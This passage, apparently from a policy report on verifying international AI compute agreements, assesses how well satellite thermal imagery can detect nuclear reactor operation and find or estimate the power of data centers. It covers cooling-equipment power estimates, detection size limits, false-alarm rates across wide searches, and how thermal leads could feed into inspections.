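Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* comes closest to a test of the method. It compares 29 sets of Landsat images, from January 2022 to March 2024, with what UN experts and others had reported about the reactors. Strong heat patterns appeared in eight months. In seven other months, the images showed only weak patterns although at least one reactor was operating, and in February 2023 they showed no distinguishable pattern over a running reactor. The method missed or nearly missed about half of the operating months the study lists.

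Beyond Parallel found no strong pattern when the reactors were reportedly off, and concludes that a strong pattern is good evidence of operation. This may be right, but the study discusses only three images from interruptions at the older reactor. A method that gave a false alarm half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of giving none in three images. 38 North's report of the warm but probably idle reactor is another reason for caution. The reference dates were also imprecise, and some came from other satellite images.

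Part of the difficulty is that Landsat's pixels are about 100 meters across, too coarse to show which of the two neighboring reactors warmed the river. In July 2023, the warmest spot near the older reactor was a foundry, and in some winters the sun warmed shallow rocks and sand in the riverbed, which then looked like a discharge. Analysts could allow for these other heat sources because they have studied the site for years and have a map of it.

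None of these analyses gives a power level in megawatts. The most precise result is a rough ranking, such as 38 North's inference of a "higher level" of operation in the winter of 2016–17. Reid and colleagues similarly think that commercial satellite images in general may show only whether a reactor is at power or shut down when the image is taken. Sharper images may improve on this. The National reported that SatVu's images of Yongbyon showed increased activity, but the article was about the company's new satellite and gave no figure for the reactors' power.

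Even a large reactor's status can remain slightly uncertain. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) quotes the IAEA's head as saying that the newer reactor, with a nominal thermal power of 100 megawatts, had "likely" been shut down since early August 2025. The lack of visible water discharge fits that assessment.

An analyst would need a model of the cooling system, as well as a sharper sensor, to recover the power from images. Aleman and Garrett's model covers cooling towers, but it requires the water flow and fan settings, which an adversary is unlikely to supply.

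### How far the comparison with computing holds

Like data centers, research reactors have legitimate uses, can vary their power for ordinary reasons, and put most of their heat into a coolant that a verifier can meter. The IAEA's monitor shows that states will accept an outside agency's heat meter on a sensitive facility, at least at a few sites and under a treaty that already gives inspectors access.

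The analogy is weakest in the conversion from heat to plutonium or computation. A reactor designer can't change the energy of a fission, and the most plutonium that a megawatt-day could yield is less than twice the limit that the IAEA's studies imply. The IAEA's 25-megawatt figure was the same in 2016 as in 1996. Computers, however, use about a billion times the physical minimum energy, and engineers keep narrowing that gap, so a limit in megawatts would soon be out of date. If computation per watt grows by 26% a year, as Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts, a heat threshold meant to catch a fixed amount of computation would have to fall to about a hundredth of its original value over 20 years.

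Nuclear inspectors can also check a reactor's power record long after the fact. Reid and colleagues describe taking small samples from a reactor's structure, where neutrons have changed the impurities by an amount that depends on the reactor's total output. Pieces of hafnium in the core can also record cumulative neutron exposure. These methods are costly, but inspectors can fall back on them if a meter fails or an operator tampers with it. A data center's heat disperses into the air or water, so a verifier who wasn't measuring it at the time can't do so later.

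Large reactors are also rarer than large data centers. Many modern data centers draw more than 25 megawatts, a level that only about ten safeguarded research reactors exceeded in 1996. A reactor needs nuclear fuel, and extracting plutonium from that fuel requires heavily shielded rooms and chemical processing that leaves traces. Inspectors can look for all of these as well as heat. AI accelerators are specialized too, but the buildings and cooling systems around them have many ordinary uses.

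Even with these advantages, the IAEA's original verification system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Better power meters on declared reactors wouldn't have helped find them. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system greatly.

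## Finding undeclared computing sites in thermal images

The companies SatVu and SynMax have published thermal images of computing sites, but both knew where the sites were before taking the images. Researchers have tested methods for recognizing data centers on known sites, mainly by looking for cooling equipment, usually in ordinary photographs. The results suggest that an analyst can recognize most data centers above about 10 megawatts but would often miss smaller ones. A search of a whole country would also turn up factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, which the verifier would need some way to rule out.

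### Images of sites that were already known

In January 2026, SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mine is a data center whose chips compete to solve numerical puzzles to earn digital money, so it gives off heat much as an AI site does. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports SatVu's claim about its own image, that the warmth of chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the campus are active and which are dormant. Neither Lagonsin nor SatVu gives the mine's electricity use at the time, so readers can't check whether the warm equipment was carrying as much load as SatVu supposed.

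The image was probably also out of date. SatVu's first satellite failed in December 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* dates the launch of its second to March 30, 2026. SatVu released the image between those dates and described it as a near-real-time view, but it was presumably about two years old. The image's age doesn't affect what the sensor could resolve, but it means SatVu wasn't monitoring the mine from orbit when it announced the result.

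SatVu markets thermal images to investors who want to know when a data center has started running. It claims that the heat is often visible days or weeks before a public announcement, though it gives no dated examples. The investor's task is easier than finding an undeclared site, because the investor already knows where the data center is and only needs to learn whether its cooling equipment has become warm.

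SynMax, another data company, describes a similar drone check in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*. A 50-megawatt building at the Vineland data center has cooling units all over its roof but looks uniformly cold. The operator had reportedly planned to start it in October 2025, and SynMax concluded that it wasn't running yet. The reasoning is sound, because a building using tens of megawatts would have warmed the cooling units. But SynMax knew the building's location, purpose and planned capacity in advance, and it took the cold roof itself as confirmation that the power was off.

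The Federation of American Scientists studied two AI data centers using ordinary rather than thermal satellite images. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from April 3 showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. The photographs were a good check on the company's schedule, but they couldn't be compared with power use because the site wasn't operating.

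The other site was Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. It has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and estimates based on that equipment put its power at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300 megawatts, which included 150 that the local utility was already supplying and 150 that xAI had requested. The estimate is consistent with that figure, but the range is wide, and 300 megawatts was the site's expected supply, not its measured use.

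The Federation of American Scientists considers such photographs better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, because little changes outside once the building is complete. It also doubts that analysts could find large data centers from scratch, since the buildings may look too generic, and it suggests thermal imaging as a subject for future research. Thermal images could help analysts monitor a finished site, as SatVu and SynMax suggest, but a generic building may still be hard to identify even if it is warm.

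### Warmer land around data centers

Fortune (2026) reports on a much larger study, in which a team led by the University of Cambridge used NASA's satellite records of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 to examine the areas around more than 6,000 known data centers. The land had warmed by about 2°C on average and by as much as 9°C in some places, and the team calculated that the effect extended about 10 kilometers. The study hadn't been peer-reviewed.

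If waste heat caused the warming, satellites might be able to find data centers by looking for warming land. The Uptime Institute notes that the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to heat from cooling systems. Andy Masley argues on his blog that the satellites were instead recording the roofs of data centers and other new buildings nearby, which are hotter than the fields they replaced. He says the land between the buildings stays at the same temperature.

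A rough calculation supports Masley, at least for the wider area. On a calm night, each square meter of ground might lose 10 watts for every degree it is warmer than its surroundings. At that rate, keeping one square kilometer 2°C warmer would take 20 megawatts, which many data centers could supply if all their heat went into the ground. Warming everything within 10 kilometers by 0.1°C would take more than 300 megawatts. The real requirement would be higher, since most of the heat leaves in moving air.

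Waste heat could contribute to the warming close to the buildings, but the study's average doesn't separate it from the effect of construction. A comparison with new warehouses of the same size would help separate the two. Without one, a verifier who searched for places that had warmed by 2°C would probably find many new industrial estates. The average also covers thousands of sites with very different power levels, so it can't be used to estimate the power of any one site.

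### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Analysts have had more success with the cooling equipment itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates a data center's power from high-resolution photographs. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and records features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space each unit occupies. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts those features into cooling capacity. The computers' power is then:

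Computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies the result by a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which it normally sets at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, that is about 212 megawatts, less than 1% above the estimate.

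Most estimates will be less accurate than that. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118% of reference values from other evidence, such as the number of chips at the site. It expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would probably have between 71 and 140 megawatts. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the agreement would be somewhat worse at a new site.

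A mistake about the type of equipment can matter much more. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was far too high for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller mistake of the same kind.

The model doesn't use temperature. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but only to tell whether a site is operating and what kind of cooling and power equipment it has. Thermal images might have helped at Fairwater, because dry equipment and cooling towers can look very different in them on a hot, dry day.

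Counting units measures the cooling a site has installed rather than the cooling it is using, so a half-empty data center and a full one would get the same estimate. Temperature could also correct this more basic limitation. Suppose a site has 60 identical chillers with a total capacity of 100 megawatts. If a thermal image shows that only 30 are warm, the site is using at most about 50 megawatts of cooling, subject to errors in the capacity estimate. If all 60 are warm, the load could be anything up to 100 megawatts, because the operator may be running every chiller below capacity.

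Amazon's standard data center buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. A search based on rows of fans could therefore overlook a large AI site even if nobody had tried to hide it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Epoch AI's record also shows that its discoveries largely depend on information from the ground. It usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, and then looks for the site in satellite images. For example, its analysts read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched the county and recognized the company's usual building design. Occasionally they find a site in the images first. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft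 sites, though these were in a business park they were already searching.

As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Many data centers below 100 megawatts are missing, and most of the listed sites are in the United States, where developers file permits and often advertise their plans. A verifier searching a country that published none of this information would have to rely much more on the images.

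### The evidence for a 10-megawatt limit

Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025) comes closer to testing a search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Because the sites were known and Clymer knew their capacities, the results show how recognition depends on size. Koopmanschap and Barten don't mention thermal data, so the classifier's success isn't evidence that infrared imaging can find data centers.

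The exact limit is uncertain. If those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts, the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the classifier might have found a site of 5 or 8 megawatts had one been included. Four sites are also a small sample, since a method that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about one time in 16.

The classifier identified every test site above 10 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% if there were 20 sites, or about 3% if there were 100. They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters at least as much in a wide search.

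Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on Clymer's analysis alone, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that aren't public.

They justify the limit by arguing that cooling equipment becomes more ordinary as a site shrinks. The table combines this argument with a calculation of how warm each site would look. The last two columns extend the earlier example of a 10-megawatt site with 2,000 square meters of warm equipment, on the assumption that this area shrinks in proportion to the heat.

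| Size of site | Typical cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Rise in one Landsat pixel | HotSat-2 pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest | 2 K | About 160 |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% | 0.2 K | About 16 |
| 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% | 0.02 K | 1 or 2 |

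According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt site could fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, where a row of tall cooling towers would look out of place. The chillers at a one-megawatt site resemble those of a hospital, hotel, supermarket or medium-sized office. A 100-kilowatt site fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units look like others of the same capacity.

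Judging by the thermal columns, a Landsat image would barely separate even the 10-megawatt site from ordinary ground. HotSat-2 could probably register the warm chillers of a one-megawatt site across 16 pixels, but it would also register a supermarket's chillers. A sharper thermal sensor would therefore do much more to help a verifier detect heat from small sites than to help it identify the source of that heat.

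Cooling towers may also become a less useful clue. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses air-cooled chillers, even though Epoch AI estimates that each building draws about 147 megawatts. Fairwater uses air-cooled condensers. The ratio of cooling equipment to building size is probably a more durable sign. A building that draws 10 megawatts in 2,000 square meters uses 5 kilowatts per square meter, which few offices, shops or warehouses could approach.

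Whether a 10-megawatt detection limit is low enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of computation, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One megawatt of H100s doing 16-bit work at 40% utilization would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks, and the classifier would probably miss a site that small. Passing 10²⁷ FLOP would take about ten years with 10 megawatts of the same chips, or around 14 months with 10 megawatts of Rubin chips doing 8-bit work at the same utilization. Satellites could therefore do a good deal today to enforce the highest of these caps but almost nothing to enforce the lowest, and smaller sites matter more with each new generation of chips.

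Deliberate concealment makes computing sites of any size harder to detect remotely. Teague and colleagues found in 2026 that thermal detection of seabed data centers was unlikely outside shallow, calm water.

### False alarms in a wide search

A verifier searching a whole country would examine far more ordinary buildings than hidden data centers, so even a small rate of false alarms would produce a long list of innocent ones. If a search covers *N* ordinary buildings and *n* hidden sites, finds a share *d* of the hidden sites and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then:

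Share of alarms that are real = *nd* / (*nd* + *Nf*)

Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings and ten undeclared data centers above 10 megawatts, and a thermal search finds nine of the ten. Ten would be a lot, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide might remain untraced after a thorough search of ownership records. That would be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips if every untraced chip were in a hidden site. The table shows the results at four assumed false-alarm rates, because nobody has published a measured rate for thermal searches of this kind.

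| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Hidden sites found | Share of alarms that are real | Inspections per hidden site found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 9 | 0.2% | 557 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 2 |

In a search of about 100,000 buildings, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would raise about 1,000 alarms, more than 99% of them false. Inspectors who could visit 20 buildings a year would need about 50 years to check them all. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of ordinary buildings, they could visit every flagged building within a year.

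The problem is worse for smaller sites, because there are more buildings to check and more of them have the cooling equipment a detector would look for. A detector that flagged every commercial building with a central chiller would flag 30,000 in every million. To find 100-kilowatt sites, it would have to look for packaged air conditioning instead, and would flag 430,000 in every million. These figures apply the US averages in the table of site sizes to other buildings, so they are only a guide, but no plausible inspection program could check so many.

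### What else looks like a data center

Some warm buildings are easy to rule out. A smelter or steelworks has surfaces far hotter than any chiller. Many offices and hotels turn their cooling down on winter nights, when a data center's servers still need it. An analyst could therefore remove a large share of the false alarms by comparing the cooling equipment, rather than the roofs, in images from several winter nights.

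Other buildings also run day and night all year. Koopmanschap and Barten list refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses among the users of steady electric power. Many of these also have substantial cooling equipment. A refrigerated warehouse needs less cooling in winter but still needs some, and a chip factory may need nearly as much in January as in July.

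Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest sites to tell apart from other data centers, because a thermal sensor can't measure any difference between them. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest reach 500 megawatts. Backup generators might help distinguish them, since a mine can usually shut down during a power cut and an ordinary data center can't. But Epoch AI reports that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need to keep running, so this clue is becoming less reliable.

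Ordinary data centers cause the same difficulty. Pilz and Heim, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated that in 2023 the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and many were probably storing files or running websites. A thermal image can't show whether the servers inside contain AI accelerators. If an agreement required states to declare only AI sites, the verifier would have to investigate every other large data center. Asking states to list all large data centers and cryptocurrency mines would let analysts cross most of them off before the search began.

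A verifier could also combine thermal images with other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest comparing satellite images with electricity records, and they describe the two as independent. They are independent in that different instruments collect them, but both can mislead a verifier about the same site. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has both rows of warm chillers and a steady demand for power, so it would cause a false alarm in both.

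Suppose a second test, applied after the search with 1,000 false alarms, keeps 90% of the hidden sites and rejects 95% of the innocent buildings. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first search, 50 false alarms and about eight hidden sites remain, and inspectors would make about seven visits for each site they found. If 100 of the false alarms are cryptocurrency mines that the second test can't reject, about 145 false alarms remain, and inspectors would make about 19 visits for each site. A second test is most useful when it depends on a different property of the building than the first search does, such as who owns it or what equipment its owner has bought.

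### From a thermal lead to an inspection

Most alarms would be wrong, so analysts should treat a warm building as a reason to investigate, not as proof of undeclared computing. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise recommend using satellite surveillance as a first filter for sites above 10 megawatts and supporting it with other evidence. Most of that evidence costs much less to gather than a site visit. An analyst could check old photographs to see when the cooling equipment arrived and whether a new substation came with it. Business records and building permits might then identify the owner and explain the heat.

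Starting with ordinary photographs would usually be cheapest, because a thermal satellite such as HotSat-2 covers little ground in each image. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial photographs cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing a country the size of France would cost around $8 million, which a government could easily afford. The verifier could then order repeated thermal images of the few hundred or few thousand buildings with enough cooling equipment to matter. Starting with thermal images would take much longer, but it would make more sense for designs like Amazon's, which have little visible equipment.

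If the building remained suspicious, the verifier could ask the state to explain it. A satisfactory answer might be as simple as the address of a registered cold store, which the verifier could check against the images. If the answer didn't match the images, the verifier could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a place that the state hasn't declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such inspections. Without the right to make them, the verifier might know that a building was probably a data center but be unable to find out what was in it.

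The inspection could be fairly short, because inspectors would only need to see whether the building contained AI accelerators, and roughly how many. They wouldn't need to measure the heat or work out what the chips had been calculating. They could recognize a cold store from the door. A cryptocurrency mine would take longer to rule out, because they would have to examine the hardware to confirm that it used specialized mining chips, which can't train an AI model.

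The state would want to know why the verifier had chosen that building, but a government may not want to reveal what its own satellites can detect. Commercial thermal images avoid this problem because anyone can buy them. The verifier could show the state dated and timed images of the warm cooling units, and other parties to the agreement could order new images to check the finding.

Colossus shows how an overhead image can lead to action. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. Residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. The site's location was already known, and anyone could count the turbines in a photograph. At an undeclared site, the verifier would see only a warm building with several possible explanations, so the state could more easily dispute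 the evidence until inspectors had been inside.
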